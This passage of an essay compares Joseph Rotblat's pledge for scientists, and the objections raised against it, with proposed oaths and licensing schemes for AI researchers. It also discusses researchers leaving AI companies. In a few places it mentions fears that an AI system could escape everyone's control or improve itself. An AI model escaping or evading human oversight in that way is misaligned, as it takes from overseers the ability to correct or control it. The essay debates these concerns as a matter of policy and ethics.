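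The frog biologists would not have broken the pledge, because they intended no harm. Rotblat, too, wrote only of "likely" consequences. National science academies later adopted a similar limit. In November 2005, about ten weeks after Rotblat died, their international body, the InterAcademy Panel, issued a statement on the misuse of biology. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* reproduces its principles, under which scientists should consider the "reasonably foreseeable consequences" of their work and refuse research that has only harmful ones. More than 60 academies signed, according to CORDIS's *Scientists asked to take responsibility for avoiding the misuse of science*, so Rotblat got part of what he had wanted from them. But the duty to refuse is narrow, because very little research has only harmful consequences.

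Unpredictability is a more serious problem for Rotblat's review committees. To be useful in this case, a committee reviewing a proposal about frog eggs would have had to foresee the argument over human cloning.

Wolpert then asked whether Western scientists should have refused to build the atomic bomb, and whether anyone would have praised their lofty moral position if Germany had built one and won the war. Rotblat's own choices are a partial answer, because he joined the project out of this fear and left once he believed that Germany had no bomb programme. But the pledge makes no exception for such a case, and he did not suggest adding one.

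The objection has less force against Bethe's 1995 appeal. By then the United States had thousands of warheads, so a physicist who declined to design another would not have left the country defenceless. Bethe also addressed scientists in every country. If all of them refused, no government would gain an advantage, but if only some did, governments whose scientists kept working would gain one. Neither Bethe nor Rotblat explained how to get every scientist to refuse.

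The French chemist and Nobel laureate Jean-Marie Lehn saw no need for an oath but came close to agreeing with them on this point. Ehsan Ullah, a Pakistani medical researcher, asked him about an oath in 2011 and described the exchange in *Do scientists need an equivalent of the Hippocratic Oath* (Woodley 2012). Lehn said that the first aim of research is to increase understanding and that people can misuse any knowledge. When Ullah asked about weapons, Lehn replied that it would be "OK" if everybody took an oath and refused to do the research.

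Wolpert's best objection was that neither scientists nor any other experts have the right to decide alone on ethical questions that affect the public, whose views may differ from theirs. He thought scientists' special duty was to make their knowledge and its possible applications public, and that elected representatives should decide what to do with it.

A scientist who turns down a job at a weapons laboratory is not deciding for the public, because the government can hire someone else. This answers Wolpert's objection as long as few scientists refuse. If they all refused, as Bethe hoped, they would be overruling an elected government on defence, so the objection grows stronger as more scientists refuse. Rotblat is especially open to it because he preferred to let scientists control science, through committees of scientists. He might have replied that the weapons threatened people in every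 country, most of whom had no vote in the countries that built them, but he did not argue this against Wolpert.

Wolpert's alternative also has a weakness. His duty to inform would often require whistle-blowing in weapons work, because scientists cannot make their knowledge public when their employer keeps it secret. At the 1997 meeting, the astronomer Martin Rees gave the example of the X-ray laser, an American weapons project. He said its failure would never have come to light if scientists had not told Congress.

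Nigel Albery of the Institute for Social Inventions, which promoted the London oath, thought the most important obstacle to acceptance was what would happen to scientists who lost their jobs for keeping the oath. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Do no harm,' scientists are told* quotes his suggestion that professional associations might put pressure on employers. In 1995 Rotblat called reprisals "a price to be paid for one's convictions", but by 2003 he wanted laws to give whistle-blowers immunity.

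### Would a code be better, or nothing at all?

The ethics committee of the International Council for Science did not object to ethical rules but doubted that scientists should start with an oath. Its director, Kathinka Evers, explained in *Formulating International Ethical Guidelines for Science (ICSU-SCRES)* that anyone who swears an oath appeals to some principle that should apply to everybody in the same position. A code states such principles, so she thought scientists should work out the code first and discuss a ceremony afterwards. Another worry was that a voluntary oath makes ethics seem optional. One possible answer was to require everyone to swear it on entering the profession, but some people found that idea antiquated.

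Rotblat would probably have accepted most of this. He repeatedly called for a code of conduct and an oath together, as if they were the same thing, and the committees he proposed would have covered scientists who never took the oath. Medicine has both, and doctors are held accountable under the code. But Rotblat did not write a code for scientists, and the pledge he recommended is too general to replace one.

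The American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*, was less sympathetic. It held a meeting on oaths in 2000, which Margot Iverson reported the following April. Participants objected that an oath might make scientists look good without changing what they did, that opponents of some kinds of research could use it to suppress that research, and that scientists would never agree on the wording. They favoured tolerance towards people writing oaths, but concluded that an oath carried very serious risks for science.

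Irving Lerch, of the American Physical Society, explained part of this unease at the association's annual meeting in February 2001. Many eminent scientists remembered the loyalty oaths of the 1950s, which were supposed to rid American universities of socialists and had disastrous results. Lerch also feared that guiding science "in the name of social virtue" would give a small elite power over research, and he noted that a project one group considers socially constructive can be exploitation to another.

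A voluntary pledge differs greatly from a loyalty oath, which scholars had to swear to keep their jobs. Nobody could use the Student Pugwash pledge to close a laboratory. The fear of suppression was still reasonable. Rotblat himself had written of imposing codes to slow research, and in 2003 he suggested that scientists might need a body like the one that can strike off doctors for misconduct. He had in mind people who publicise false findings, but such a body could also use its power against unpopular research.

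People also disagreed over the wording. Vivian Weil, who directed a centre for professional ethics in Illinois, told the 2001 meeting that she had collected 101 existing or proposed codes for scientists and engineers. *Science body snubs 'impractical' ethics oath* (Farrar, 2001) reported that the association's committee on scientific freedom and responsibility had decided that an oath was neither practical nor useful. The committee's chairman said that the wider scientific community had shown only "tepid interest".

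Rotblat admitted that this was a blow. He was encouraged by the thousands of young scientists who had signed, and argued that cloning and genetically modified food were making a pledge more important because science now affected people more directly. Peter Blair, the head of the research society Sigma Xi, doubted that one oath could work for everyone but thought the discussion leading up to it might matter more than the oath itself. Rotblat had made a similar claim for the pledge, which suggests that a university could get much of the benefit from the ethics course alone.

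### Do pledges change what scientists do?

Neither Rotblat nor these critics cited any measurement of whether people who sign a pledge later behave differently. Rotblat counted signatures, which show that students liked the pledge but not that any of them turned down a job because of it.

Even medicine offers little evidence on whether taking an oath promotes good conduct. *Public perceptions of the Hippocratic Oath in the U.K. 2023* raises the question without settling it. It found that 85 per cent of the British public believe their own doctors have taken the oath, although only about 70 per cent of medical schools use it. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, holds no record of who has sworn, so nobody could use its records to compare the disciplinary histories of doctors who did and did not take the oath.

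Comparing scientists who signed with scientists who refused would not settle the question either, because students who choose to sign probably already have stronger views about weapons work. A fairer test would compare how many graduates went to work for weapons laboratories in whole classes from before and after a university introduced the pledge.

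## Why do advocates of an oath for AI researchers cite Rotblat, and does the comparison hold?

Few advocates of an oath for AI researchers rely on Rotblat. Most take medicine as their model, and those who name him tend to do so in a single sentence, to show that the idea has a history. The writers on AI who give his example the most weight admire him for leaving Los Alamos, and they generally do not call for an oath.

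### Oaths modelled on medicine

In January 2018 Microsoft's book *The Future Computed* raised the possibility of a Hippocratic oath for coders. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, responded with a draft adapted from a doctors' oath that the American physician Louis Lasagna wrote in 1964. VentureBeat's *For the sake of us all, AI practitioners need a Hippocratic oath* includes the line "My responsibility includes these related problems", which comes straight from Lasagna's oath.

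Virginia Eubanks's *A Hippocratic Oath for Data Science* (2018) also opened with Lasagna's formula. Families she had interviewed told her that digital tools worsened bias and violated their basic rights, and she wanted people like them to have a say in what data scientists owe the public.

The surgeon Dana Suskind (2025), in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*, proposed a "Hinton Oath", named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The idea came from a ceremony where new medical students, including Suskind's son, recited an oath. Gams (2025), in *The Oath of Researchers and Developers*, also started from the doctors' oath and adapted it for everyone who does research or builds technology.

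Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University in New York, wants AI engineering to become a licensed profession like law or medicine, with a code of ethics that puts safety above profit. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, placed her hopes in individual engineers, whom she called "people with the actual power to shape AI". She explained the plan again in an October 2026 interview, Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers*. A professional association would set standards, investigate complaints, discipline members and protect them. Despite the name, Sharma is mainly proposing a licence and an enforceable code, which would bind engineers whether or not they were willing to swear an oath.

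Medicine is a doubtful model for an AI researchers' oath, for reasons that also applied to Rotblat's comparison of scientists with doctors. In *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?*, D'Agostino (2022) asked researchers and people in the technology business for their views. Valerie Pasquarella, an environmental scientist who favoured an oath, pointed out that AI researchers need no licence and may never meet the people their work affects most. The computer scientist Daniel Roy called the analogy with medicine "too impoverished" to guide AI research. D'Agostino added that people who work on AI come from fields as different as farming, finance and the military, while doctors have a common training.

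### What writers on AI take from Rotblat

In *Do we need a Hippocratic Oath for artificial intelligence scientists?* (2021), Nikolaos Siafakas, a lung specialist who later joined the computer science department at the University of Crete, cites Popper's and Rotblat's proposals as precedents that failed. He suggests that oaths for scientists never caught on because they "came very late", when nuclear weapons already existed and nobody could stop the arms race. He argues that AI scientists can still act before the worst danger arrives.

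Lateness cannot be the whole explanation. British scientific workers tried to promote an oath in 1917, long before nuclear weapons, and dropped it as impractical. The American Association for the Advancement of Science gave much the same reason in 2001. Siafakas made his argument before ChatGPT was released, and if an oath has to come before an arms race starts, it may already be too late for an AI oath.

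Siafakas also describes all the earlier proposals as based on "first, do no harm". This fits the Student Pugwash pledge fairly well but not Popper's oath, which begins with the search for truth. He doesn't mention the Uppsala Code, although its rule against military research is a closer precedent for his own ban on weapons than anything in Popper.

In 2019, the British mathematician Hannah Fry called for mathematicians and computer engineers to take an oath. A company blog post about her, *An "ethical pledge" would commit scientists to think more deeply* (Ferrari, 2019), similarly cites Popper and Rotblat to show that others had made the case before her. The history is accurate, but an idea's age is not a reason to adopt it, particularly when scientific bodies have considered and rejected it.

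Other writers cite Rotblat for what he did. In Scientific American's *This Year's Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI* (2024), the mathematician Y Cooper offers him as a better model for AI researchers than Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. Cooper quotes Rotblat on how scientists get caught up in weapons work ("It becomes an addiction and you just go on") and find a justification afterwards. Cooper thinks this describes the prevailing attitude in AI research very well. The article suggests using prestige to change it, with prize committees and film-makers honouring the people who refuse, and does not call for an oath.

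Cooper's modern examples resemble Rotblat's case only loosely. Ed Newton-Rex left Stability AI in 2023, and Suchir Balaji left OpenAI in 2024, because their employers trained models on copyrighted work without paying for it. Newton-Rex objected to one practice and might have stayed if the company had changed it, whereas Rotblat left because he thought the entire project had lost its purpose.

Cooper also praises Meredith Whittaker, who in 2018 voiced Google employees' objections to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for AI to support drone surveillance and targeting. By acting together and getting Google to give up the contract, the employees came closer than Rotblat did to the collective refusal that Hans Bethe asked for in 1995. But the Pentagon continued with other contractors, and Bethe's appeal had the same weakness, since others could do the work that some scientists refused.

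An essay in Common Dreams against a Manhattan Project for AI calls Rotblat the only scientist to resign from the original project on ethical grounds. It quotes his complaint that the nuclear age began in secrecy, disregarding the openness on which science depends. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (Common Dreams, December 2026) draws a broader lesson for AI developers from the bomb's history, that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a profound moral and political responsibility. This is close to Rotblat's view, but a researcher could accept it and still see no need for an oath.

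Rotblat's case against the neutrality of science would be more useful to the advocates, but they have made little use of it. In 1999, as Times Higher Education reported, he complained that many scientists still clung to precepts such as "science should be done for its own sake". The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita found a related attitude among the bomb's builders when he read Richard Rhodes's history of the project to learn why they had kept going. *Why would anyone build it?* (Tallarita, 2026) quotes Oppenheimer's remark that people find the deep things in science because it is possible to find them. Tallarita observes that if discovery is inevitable, there seems no point in asking whether anyone should build the thing. Rotblat would reply that a person is responsible for taking part even if somebody else would have done the work, a principle that applies as easily to an AI engineer as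 to a physicist.

### Siafakas's oath beside the Student Pugwash pledge

The pledge Rotblat endorsed has four sentences, and Siafakas's oath has eleven. The two texts overlap more than Siafakas's single mention of Rotblat suggests.

| Student Pugwash pledge | Siafakas's oath | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Work for a better world in which people use science responsibly | Make AI beneficial for humanity, and share knowledge with colleagues to make it safe | Siafakas adds a duty to share knowledge |
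| Never use one's education for a purpose intended to harm people or the environment | Never use AI to develop lethal weapons, never engage in cyberwar or data poisoning, and respect the environment | Siafakas bans weapons work whatever its purpose |
| Consider the ethical implications of one's work before acting | Consider all ethical implications before acting, by evaluating the consequences for humankind | Almost none |
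| Accept that the demands may be great, because individual responsibility is the first step to peace | Take all necessary steps against corruption and misconduct, even at the risk of one's life | Siafakas demands far more courage |

The third promise is worded so much like the pledge that Siafakas probably took it from there, though he does not credit the pledge. If so, at least one AI oath takes some of its language from Rotblat's campaign.

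A believer in deterrence could sign the students' pledge and still develop nuclear weapons, but developing one with AI would break Siafakas's oath whatever the developer intended. The drawback is that his oath also rules out weapons for self-defence, as the Uppsala Code did. Gams, by contrast, accepts military work unless its harm clearly outweighs its benefit, and he forbids fully autonomous weapons for use on people and any decisive role for AI in using nuclear bombs.

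Siafakas's greatest fear is a superintelligent AI, far more capable than any human, that people cannot control. People who take his oath promise to make AI safe and to think about the consequences, but they don't promise not to build such an AI. A researcher at a leading AI company could sincerely claim to be keeping these promises already. Suskind addresses the danger directly with a promise not to create tools that people cannot oversee, control or reverse. Read strictly, this might forbid publishing a powerful model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because a company cannot recall them once other people have copies.

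People who take the draft oath in the University of Oxford's *Oxford Oath and open letter text* promise to make their work governable, to be honest about it and to build with restraint. The oath does not list forbidden work. The accompanying letter acknowledges that individuals differ widely in their power to change things or speak out, and its signatories promise to "exercise wisdom in giving voice to conscience" when conscience and profession conflict. This is realistic about junior staff, but it also lets signatories decide that it is wiser to stay silent.

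The advocates also disagree about enforcement. Under Siafakas's proposal, people who break the oath could lose the right to work in AI. He wants ethics committees, regulators with power over funding and eventually an international treaty to support the oath. Gams's oath would have researchers promise to promote only colleagues who follow it and to remove the others from scientific ranks. Some of his examples come from political disputes about sex and gender. Critics of Rotblat's pledge feared that people would use an oath to drive out unpopular views, and Gams's version makes that fear much more reasonable.

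D'Agostino found no agreement on whether the field needs one oath or several. Siafakas wanted a single universal text, while the investor Spiros Margaris would allow any number. Lemarchand had already criticised the discussions that followed Rotblat's 1999 speech for concentrating on wording. He thought the important thing was for students to think at some point about their responsibility and commit themselves to acting on it.

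### Leaving, staying and speaking out

In the autumn of 2026, AI researchers were arguing about a choice much like Rotblat's. Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September. He warned that people in the industry feared superhuman systems that "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Queally, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*). Coxon announced his reasons on the day he left, as the Uppsala Code asks of scientists who stop work on grounds of conscience, whereas Rotblat had to pretend that he was leaving because of his wife.

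In October, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that he had long played down his colleagues' warnings, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved. He had told himself that the catastrophic risks, if real, were remote and that others would find the fixes in time. Rotblat came to a similar judgement about his own argument for the bomb. Both men had seen how easily an intelligent person can reason his way into continuing, which weakens any oath that relies only on the signer's conscience.

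Joe Benton chose a middle course by moving to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. Benton (2026), who explained the move in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, believes that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. An outside evaluator can still use technical knowledge of AI without helping a company beat its competitors, much as Rotblat used his knowledge of physics to expose the fallout from the hydrogen bomb.

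Sharma makes the best case for staying. She told Gosier that a recognised profession would let engineers refuse an order that broke its safety standards without resigning. James Franck and Leo Szilard had no such protection when they stayed on the bomb project and argued against a surprise attack on Japan, which the government carried out anyway. A professional association might not have changed that decision, but it would have given dissenters support beyond their own memorandum.

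Speaking out can also lead to disputes that an oath would not settle. A researcher who had sworn to warn the public could still mishandle confidential information, and a company could use a confidentiality rule to punish a warning. Somebody independent would have to examine the evidence. Rotblat's pledge does not provide for this, but Sharma's association could do it if its members did not all depend on the same few employers.

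### How AI development differs from the bomb project

The Manhattan Project was a secret government programme to make one kind of weapon, while AI companies sell general-purpose systems to the public. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes two experts who say the nuclear world has "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability. The harm comes later, when users use a model for attacks on infrastructure, biological weapons or false information.

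This difference makes the Student Pugwash pledge much weaker for AI. A physicist at Los Alamos knew what the product was for, but engineers who improve a general-purpose model can truthfully say that they intend to help programmers and patients, and so keep the promise not to work for a purpose "intended to harm". Suskind proposes that engineers ask before release who benefits, who bears the risks and what might happen beyond the immediate use. That is a better test for AI than intention, but a harder one, because it requires the foresight that Wolpert thought scientists lacked.

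The two cases could become more alike. Gibbons notes that a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024, and that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025. If a government took over the work and classified it, Rotblat's complaints about secrecy would apply directly. Gibbons also finds the nuclear comparison a helpful warning about concentrated power, since an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions.

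The second difference is that Rotblat left after his original reason for working on the bomb had gone, when he learned that Germany had no bomb programme. People who defend fast AI development still have their reason. Sharma told Gosier that comparably powerful models are coming out of China, and that she does not expect the United States to slow down unless its competitors agree to do the same. An AI researcher who believes in the race is therefore in Rotblat's position of 1943, when he was eager enough to join, rather than that of late 1944, when he left. His example is a reason for such a person to keep checking whether the race still justifies the work, but not a reason to leave now.

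Tallarita traces the argument to 1940, when the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls warned the British government that a uranium bomb would probably kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. But they added that Germany might be building one, that no shelter would protect people against it, and that the best reply would be the threat of a similar weapon. Wolpert made much the same point against Rotblat's pledge when he asked what would have happened if Germany had got the bomb first.

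The race argument applies poorly to the danger that Coxon, Benton and Bengio fear most. A government with a bomb may hold back because its enemy has one too, but if the danger is an AI system that escapes everyone's control, owning a second one deters nobody. The argument then has to rest on the claim that a careful developer should develop the technology before a careless one does. Benton's account counts against this, because he thinks competition makes all the companies less careful. The argument is still reasonable if the main fear is that a hostile state will use AI as a weapon, and much of the disagreement about leaving depends on which of these dangers people take more seriously.

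A third problem is timing, because Rotblat designed his appeal for new graduates. Coxon had spent three years training models before he resigned, and the people who decide what the companies build graduated long ago. A pledge introduced at universities now would take years to reach people in those positions. The advocates have partly dealt with this. Siafakas would have working AI scientists take his oath as well as students, the Oxford draft is for practitioners, and the kind of licence Sharma wants would cover everyone who needed one to keep working. Sharma admits that licensing is "not a quick fix", and thinks engineers first need places where they can meet freely and share information.

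The last difference may matter most. Bethe asked scientists to withhold their skills because governments needed those skills to build new weapons. Benton writes that the leading AI companies are racing to build systems that can improve themselves. If such systems take over much of the programming, one engineer's refusal will hinder a company less, and Sharma's confidence in the power of individual engineers will no longer be justified.

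None of the main AI oaths deals with this. A licensing body could require a qualified human to approve important work no matter how much of it a model had done, which would keep some human skills scarce by law. Otherwise, the power to refuse will probably pass to the researchers who set the direction and the executives who approve spending and releases. Meredith Thring's 1987 London oath was for executives as well as scientists and engineers, so in that respect it suits the AI industry better than the students' pledge Rotblat chose.
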